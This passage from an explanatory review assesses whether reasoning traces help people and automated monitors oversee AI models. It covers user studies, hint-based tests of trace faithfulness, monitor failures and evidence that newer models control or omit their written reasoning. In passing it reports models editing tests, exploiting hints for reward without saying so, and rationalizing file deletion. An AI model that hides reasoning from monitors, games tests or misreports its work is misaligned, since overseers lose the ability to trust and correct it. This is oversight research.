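| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 |

The differences are large, but Bhambri and colleagues tested whether they were statistically significant only between full traces and a fourth kind of text, which a program had assembled from the relevant facts. They also measured only opinions. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people with summaries correctly judged slightly fewer answers than people with full traces, so the easier text did not improve their judgments. Biswas and Kambhampati worked on both experiments, so the low ratings for traces do not come from two independent research groups.

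### Making the steps easier to check

A better layout might make a trace both pleasant to read and useful for finding mistakes. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write its reasoning as separate steps, each containing everything a reader needed to check it. Each step had labels for its goals, premises and results, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. A comparison group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

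The 80 participants included in the analysis checked the model's answers to four school mathematics problems, two of which it had got wrong. If they thought an answer was wrong, they could explain the mistake, and the model would try again.

| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
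| People who recognized at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People rated the structured version significantly easier and more useful, but they judged no more answers correctly with it. Neither accuracy nor trust ratings differed significantly. The last row is more worrying, because two-thirds of the people with structured steps missed both wrong answers, compared with fewer than half of the others. Schröppel did not test this difference, but a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

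The reason may be that the structured reasoning was about three times as long as the ordinary kind, because every step repeated the information it needed. A reader could check any one step more easily but had much more to read. Someone checking a wrong answer usually doesn't know which step to check, so making each step self-contained may save less effort than the extra reading requires.

To stop people from using other tools, Schröppel excluded 36 of the original 122 participants for repeatedly copying text from the problem or the answer. At work, however, copying a calculation into another program would be a good way to check it.

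### Finding a planted mistake

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. The researchers recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. The problems covered school arithmetic, factual questions that required several pieces of information, and logic puzzles. The researchers kept only the 27 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats.

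They then planted one mistake in each of 42 traces, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the problem. Participants read the same problem in all six formats, some with a mistake and some without. For each one, they chose the step they thought contained the mistake, or answered that there was none or that they could not tell.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound traces | Planted mistakes located |
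|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority result of several attempts, with an agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ from what helps them check reasoning. The clearest case is the plan, which was the most popular format, but with which people found only 57.1% of the planted mistakes, compared with 95.5% with plain steps. A plan may look organized but still place an idea far from the line where it goes wrong.

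The divergence is smaller than it sounds. Thirteen participants chose the plan as their overall favourite and 11 chose plain steps. Plain steps got the most votes for detecting errors (16), and the format with smaller problems got the most for locating them (13). People also located the most mistakes in those two formats. Participants seem to have had a fair idea of what helped them find errors, but other things also mattered to their overall preference.

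The false-alarm rates are weak evidence too, because each format had at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and faulty traces. The lowest and highest rates, 7.7% and 20.8%, would fit 2 of 26 judgments and 5 of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences in locating mistakes are much larger, but the formats were not all tested with the same mistakes. For the factual questions, the researchers planted mistakes only in the last two formats in the table, because those could contain a false statement without changes to the source text. The template may therefore have scored low partly because its mistakes were harder to find.

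The same experiment tested whether readers could pick out the steps that mattered most. Their choices of the key step agreed only modestly, scoring between 0.11 and 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Organizing the text into a plan or smaller problems did not raise the score.

### Which steps affected later ones

To explain an answer with a trace, a reader has to know which parts of the trace affected the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a simple version of this skill. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 15 easy arithmetic problems. For a chosen sentence in a trace, they removed only one earlier sentence and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If the new version differed in meaning from the original, the earlier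 sentence had influenced it.

The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 multiple-choice questions. In each question, they saw a sentence and had to pick the one of four earlier sentences whose removal would change it. They also saw how the new version would begin.

Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With 80 people, that difference is reliable but too small to be useful. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

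One of the questions shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem is to find the total distance. The chosen sentence in the trace gives the length of each sprint. It depends on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model begins by considering what it should find first. Another earlier sentence looks like the obvious source because it contains the figure of 60 metres, but removing it does not change the chosen sentence, presumably because the model can still find the figure in the problem.

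A reader who picked the sentence with the figure would be wrong under the researchers' definition, but the choice would be reasonable. Removing one sentence at a time misses the influence of information that appears in two places, because the other copy remains. The method also counts a change in what the model writes next as an influence, even if the model would still reach the same total. Readers may understand poorly what drives the wording of a trace but understand better which facts the answer needs.

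Participants also did much better on R1's traces, where they scored 37.8%, than on Qwen's, where they scored 20.9%, which is worse than guessing. They evidently had some consistent idea of how one sentence leads to another, and it fitted R1 much better than Qwen. Someone who has learned to read one model's traces may therefore misread another's. But each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, so the choice of sentences could explain some of the difference.

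Levy and colleagues used only problems that the models solved correctly, so their experiment shows that readers misunderstand how a trace developed, not that they miss mistakes in it. In the sprint problem, a reader can check that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing which sentence led to which.

### Why the experiments disagree

The most favourable conclusion comes from *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which includes a small experiment on an unusual task. Twenty volunteers judged how far one member of an online community trusted another, based on a diagram of who trusted whom. They answered 12 questions twice, once without help and once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning, and rated their confidence each time. The researchers conclude that such reasoning makes the results easier to explain and encourages users to accept them.

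This conclusion is compatible with the less encouraging results because the comparison was with no AI help. The volunteers did not know the concepts involved, and the models were right about two-thirds of the time on this dataset, so anyone who followed the reasoning would probably have improved. Wang and colleagues hid the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning, but reasoning that stops just before its conclusion often makes the conclusion easy to guess. Any gain could therefore have come from the answer rather than the explanation. Answering each question twice may also have helped.

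The experiments that measured people's judgments differ in several such ways:

| Experiment | Comparison | Mistakes that people could meet | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | The AI's answer alone | Real ones, in half of the answers | Accept or reject answers to very hard problems |
| Schröppel | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Real ones, in half of the answers | Accept or reject answers to school mathematics |
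| Lim and colleagues | Other formats | Planted ones, each in a single step | Find the faulty step |
| Levy and colleagues | Guessing | None in the final answers | Pick the sentence that influenced another |
| Wang and colleagues | No AI help | Not reported separately | Make their own judgment with the AI's answer hidden |

Only the experiment by Palod and colleagues can show what a trace adds to an answer that people already have. An answer alone can persuade people, as the deceptive labels on headlines did in Danry and colleagues' study, so an experiment that adds the answer and the reasoning together cannot separate their effects.

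One group of people found 95.5% of planted errors, while another accepted more than half of R1's wrong answers. The kind of mistake probably explains much of this gap. A planted mistake contradicted something else on the page, such as the problem or an earlier step, so a reader could find it by comparison. R1's real mistakes came in problems that most participants could not solve. Some may have been a wrong choice of method, with every later line following correctly from it.

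The instructions mattered too. Lim and colleagues had people look for a faulty step in every trace, much as a cognitive forcing function makes people think before they accept advice. Chatbot users, who have no such instruction, usually want the answer and may read the trace only if something about the answer bothers them.

The type of text may also matter. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, post-hoc explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4, much as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Raw traces raised acceptance of right answers by the same amount but did not raise acceptance of wrong ones. A model that writes a post-hoc explanation has instructions to defend the answer, while a trace can contain hesitations and abandoned attempts that make a reader cautious. The difference between the two kinds of text is small enough to be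 chance, but if it is real, rewriting a messy trace as a smooth explanation would remove some signs of error.

Half of the answers in two of these experiments were wrong, a much higher error rate than users of current models would see in school mathematics. Someone who checks fifty traces and finds no mistakes has good reason to expect none in the next. According to the theory of cognitive effort, that person will soon stop reading, so even a format that works well in an experiment may do little to help people catch rare mistakes in everyday use.

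## What the findings mean for overseeing AI by reading its reasoning

Most of the people in these experiments were deciding whether to take a program's advice. Oversight instead means checking a model's conduct, that is, whether it did what people asked in a way they would accept. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says oversight includes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

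Most of the experiments measured how well people judged answers, which doesn't show how well they would catch misconduct by a model. Suppose a company has a model speed up a slow program, and the model reports that all the tests now pass. The customer wants to know whether the program works, while an overseer wants to know whether the model edited the tests. Checking whether the program works doesn't answer the overseer's question, because a model could edit the tests and still produce a working program, or behave perfectly and produce a broken one.

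### Faults that nobody looks for

Users of expert systems mostly opened explanations when they were puzzled or in doubt. Reviewers who can't read everything may do the same with a model's reasoning. Suppose 50 of a model's outputs are faulty, but only 10 of those look odd. Reviewers who read the reasoning only when an output looks odd will find at most 10 of the 50, however well they read.

The number of faults found depends on how many traces of faulty outputs people open and how often they then notice the fault. For the table, suppose 40 sound outputs also look odd, so these reviewers open 50 traces.

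| Which traces reviewers open | Share of faults they notice in those traces | Faults found, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 odd-looking ones | 100% | 10 |
| The 50 odd-looking ones | 60% | 6 |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 30 |
| 50 chosen at random | 100% | 2 or 3 on average |

Replacing a mediocre reader with a perfect one catches 4 more faults, while having the mediocre reader open every trace catches 24 more. The 950 outputs that nobody questioned are only slightly safer than the batch as a whole, with 40 faults, a rate of 4.2% compared with 5%. A reviewer who read 50 of them at random would expect to find about two faults, which would suggest that dozens more remained.

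Automated monitors remove this limit because they can read every trace. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. But the monitor has to be running. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of chains of thought, another name for reasoning traces, would probably have caught the agents' activity if it had been running.

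People still have to judge what a monitor reports. In the invented case, a monitor that flagged 80% of the faulty outputs and 4% of the sound ones would send reviewers 78 reports, 40 of them right and 38 wrong, and miss the other 10 faults. A reviewer reading one of these reports is again deciding whether to take a program's advice, so the older findings about persuasive explanations apply to the report even if they don't apply to the trace. There seem to be no direct tests of how well people judge monitors' reports.

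*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well monitors judge reasoning. A jury of three OpenAI models assessed another model's analyses of whether pieces of code had security flaws, and rated each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer.

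On 59 analyses by one model, the jury's label matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect". When Li and colleagues tightened the instructions to require quotations from the code, the jury accepted almost no analyses.

In one case, a model claimed that a special character inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. All three jurors accepted this. Two people rejected it because the commands that measure and copy the text both stop at that character. A plausible technical explanation persuaded the monitor, much as such explanations persuade people.

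The jurors were judging whether an analysis was right, which may be harder than spotting a plain statement of bad intent, and they were older models than the best now available. But they had everything they needed and still missed most of the mistakes, which is a good reason to test a monitor on known faults before relying on it.

### What a reasoning trace records

Unlike MYCIN's rule traces, a reasoning trace comes with no guarantee that it shows what produced the answer.

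| | Rule trace | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | The program's record of the rules it used | Text that the model generates before its answer |
| Connection to the answer | The listed rules produced it | The model can use the text in writing the answer, but may depend on it only slightly |
| What may be missing | The reasons for the rules | Anything that influenced the answer but that the model did not write down |
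| What a reader can check | The facts entered about the case | The stated steps, but not whether they are the real or only ones |

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several results showing that the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer can be loose. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. William Merrill, who took part, told the magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models' traces had very little effect on the answers. These experiments all predate today's leading models.

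A more direct test of whether a trace is faithful is to influence the model's answer and see whether the trace mentions the influence. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favors answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether the reasoning traces of 12 models with public weights acknowledged hints that had changed the models' answers. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. The share of these changed answers whose traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. For the least acknowledged kind of hint, the share was 35.5%. How developers had trained a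 model mattered more to its acknowledgment rate than the model's size.

Young cites an earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), which used the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Most of Young's models therefore seem to do better than the two that first caused concern, but models differ so much that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

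Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found that R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The high rate for harmful hints is reassuring for oversight only if it holds generally, and other evidence suggests it doesn't. Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward, which is closer to real misconduct, and found that the models' traces mentioned exploiting the hints less than 2% of the time.

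All these rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

What an overseer can infer from a trace that doesn't mention a hint depends heavily on the model. Suppose a hint changes 30 of 100 answers, and traces never mention the hint when it had no effect.

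| | A model that mentions 40% of such influences | A model that mentions 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that mention the hint | 12 | 27 |
| Traces that do not | 88 | 73 |
| Answers the hint changed, among traces that do not mention it | 18 (20%) | 3 (4%) |

Before reading a trace, the overseer should put the chance that the hint changed a given answer at 30%. A trace that doesn't mention the hint lowers that chance to 20% for the first model and 4% for the second. For either model, a mention confirms that the hint changed the answer. Traces are therefore much better for confirming an influence than for ruling one out, at least until someone has measured how often a particular model fails to mention its influences.

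An explanation in the final answer would be even worse. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers that users see. A trace can contain these words without admitting that the hint mattered, so 87.5% is probably too high as an estimate of how often traces admit it. The gap is still a strong reason to read the trace instead of the explanation the model gives afterwards.

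### A poor explanation can still be good evidence

Reading traces can still help an overseer, even if they omit important influences and smooth reasoning wins people over when the answer is wrong. The overseer is looking for signs of misconduct, not for reasons to agree. Similarly, an accountant investigating fraud can find it in a single payment to an invented supplier, even if the books explain the business poorly.

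Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. They accept that traces are incomplete but argue that reading them can still add a valuable layer of safety. Misbehaving models have often stated what they were doing, in phrases such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such statements are useful to an overseer even if most of the trace explains nothing.

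They give two reasons to expect such evidence. The first is necessity. Almost all leading models are Transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word they write. A long enough chain of steps doesn't fit into those layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A complicated plan to cause harm may therefore leave evidence in the text. The second reason is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

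Training also gives a trace an advantage over a post-hoc explanation. Developers typically reward a model for its final answer, so the model learns to make that answer look helpful and harmless. If they don't grade the trace, training puts less pressure on it to look good, and it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answer.

Some experimental evidence supports Korbak and colleagues. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues built a set of tests for how well monitors can detect what a model is doing. They found that, in practical settings, monitors that read reasoning traces did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer traces were usually easier to monitor. Leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

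The argument is also unaffected by much of the older evidence. Levy and colleagues found that readers could hardly tell which sentence in a trace had influenced a later one, but an overseer who finds a plan to edit the tests doesn't need to know which sentence led to it. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted about as many wrong answers with a trace as without one, but most of them couldn't do the mathematics they were checking, and recognizing a statement of intent takes much less expertise.

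A reasoning trace can contain excuses as well as admissions. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files after writing, "These look like test copies, so removing them is safe". This gives the overseer a reason to agree, but the overseer has to check the files to find out whether the claim is true. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning or rationalization in a trace can mislead a monitor even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

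The argument from necessity also has a gap. As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have to write down some of its reasoning on a hard task without writing down the incriminating part. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives evidence from harmless behaviors that this is a practical concern. Korbak and colleagues also say that a clean trace is not strong evidence of safety when a model doesn't need to write down its reasoning at all.

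A monitor may succeed without needing the reasoning trace. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. It could, but so could a simple rule that used only the final answer. To measure what a trace adds, researchers have to compare monitors with and without it, just as studies of expert systems needed a group without explanations.

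### Models need written reasoning less

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that traces might not remain useful, and by the end of 2026 there was good evidence that they were becoming less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December article, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

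One of those properties is the need to write reasoning down. UK AISI measured it with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was hard to keep up over very long traces. UK AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

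The jump from 6 minutes to 40 weakens the argument from necessity. If misconduct takes no more reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, Astra may not have to write any of it down. Overseers would then have to rely on its propensity to write down reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which is less dependable. But mathematics may be a poor guide to other tasks, and a long project with many steps could still require written notes.

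OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Its researchers studied how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and when their design changes in certain ways. Later training by reward, or on text that other models wrote, can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the forum writer draganover gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction.

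In March 2026, OpenAI called it good news that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning traces. In September, as Davies and Bearman recount, the company reported that Astra was substantially better at this than its predecessors and that its traces were substantially harder to monitor. Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, but described its traces as still legible and informative. A model that can control its traces won't necessarily use that ability to hide anything.

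### Practices the evidence favors

The findings on expert systems and on language models support some ways of overseeing AI better than others.

| Practice | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Have a monitor read every trace, along with the model's actions | Good support from tests, but less certain for the newest models |
| Treat an open statement of misconduct as evidence, but never a clean trace as proof of good conduct | Strong support from hint tests on more than a dozen models |
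| Check claims in the trace against something independent, such as the files the model changed | Good support from experiments on advice, but little direct testing in oversight |
| Read a random sample of outputs that nobody flagged | Follows from the arithmetic, but researchers have hardly tested it with reviewers |
| Test reviewers on monitors' reports, including false ones | The method worked well in studies of advice, but is apparently untried here |
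| Avoid rewarding models for traces that look good | A plausible mechanism, with mixed evidence on how much small amounts matter |

The last practice conflicts with what readers like. People in the earlier experiments found summaries and post-hoc explanations easier to read or more helpful than raw traces. If developers trained models to write traces that readers rated highly, they might get tidier text with fewer signs of trouble. Korbak and colleagues worry that this could happen unintentionally, because someone who rates answers with the trace in view may be influenced by it, and the model then learns from those ratings. For the same reason, they make no recommendation on whether companies should show traces to the public.

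Companies have already rewarded reasoning traces by accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on reasoning text in 8% of training episodes. OpenAI investigated a similar mistake of its own and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence resolved about 80% of the concern. Occasional accidents may do little harm, but rewarding traces deliberately and on a large scale could still be unsafe.

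Outside overseers also need better access. Users often see only a summary of the trace, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that some Anthropic models leave the reasoning out by default. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can omit hesitations and corrections and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Companies have reasons to withhold raw traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw traces from companies under agreed terms.

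Davies and Bearman also want developers to regularly publish measurements of whether traces are readable and faithful, how much harmful behavior monitors miss, and how much better monitors do with the trace than without it. They reviewed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none reported everything they recommend, although each item was reported by at least one of them. OpenAI reported Astra's decline and released the model anyway, so publication might not be enough to change what companies do.

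Training might also make traces more useful without rewarding models for pleasing a reader or a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for how much information its trace contains about its output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. Researchers had altered these models for the experiment, so it is too early to say whether the method would work on a leading commercial model.
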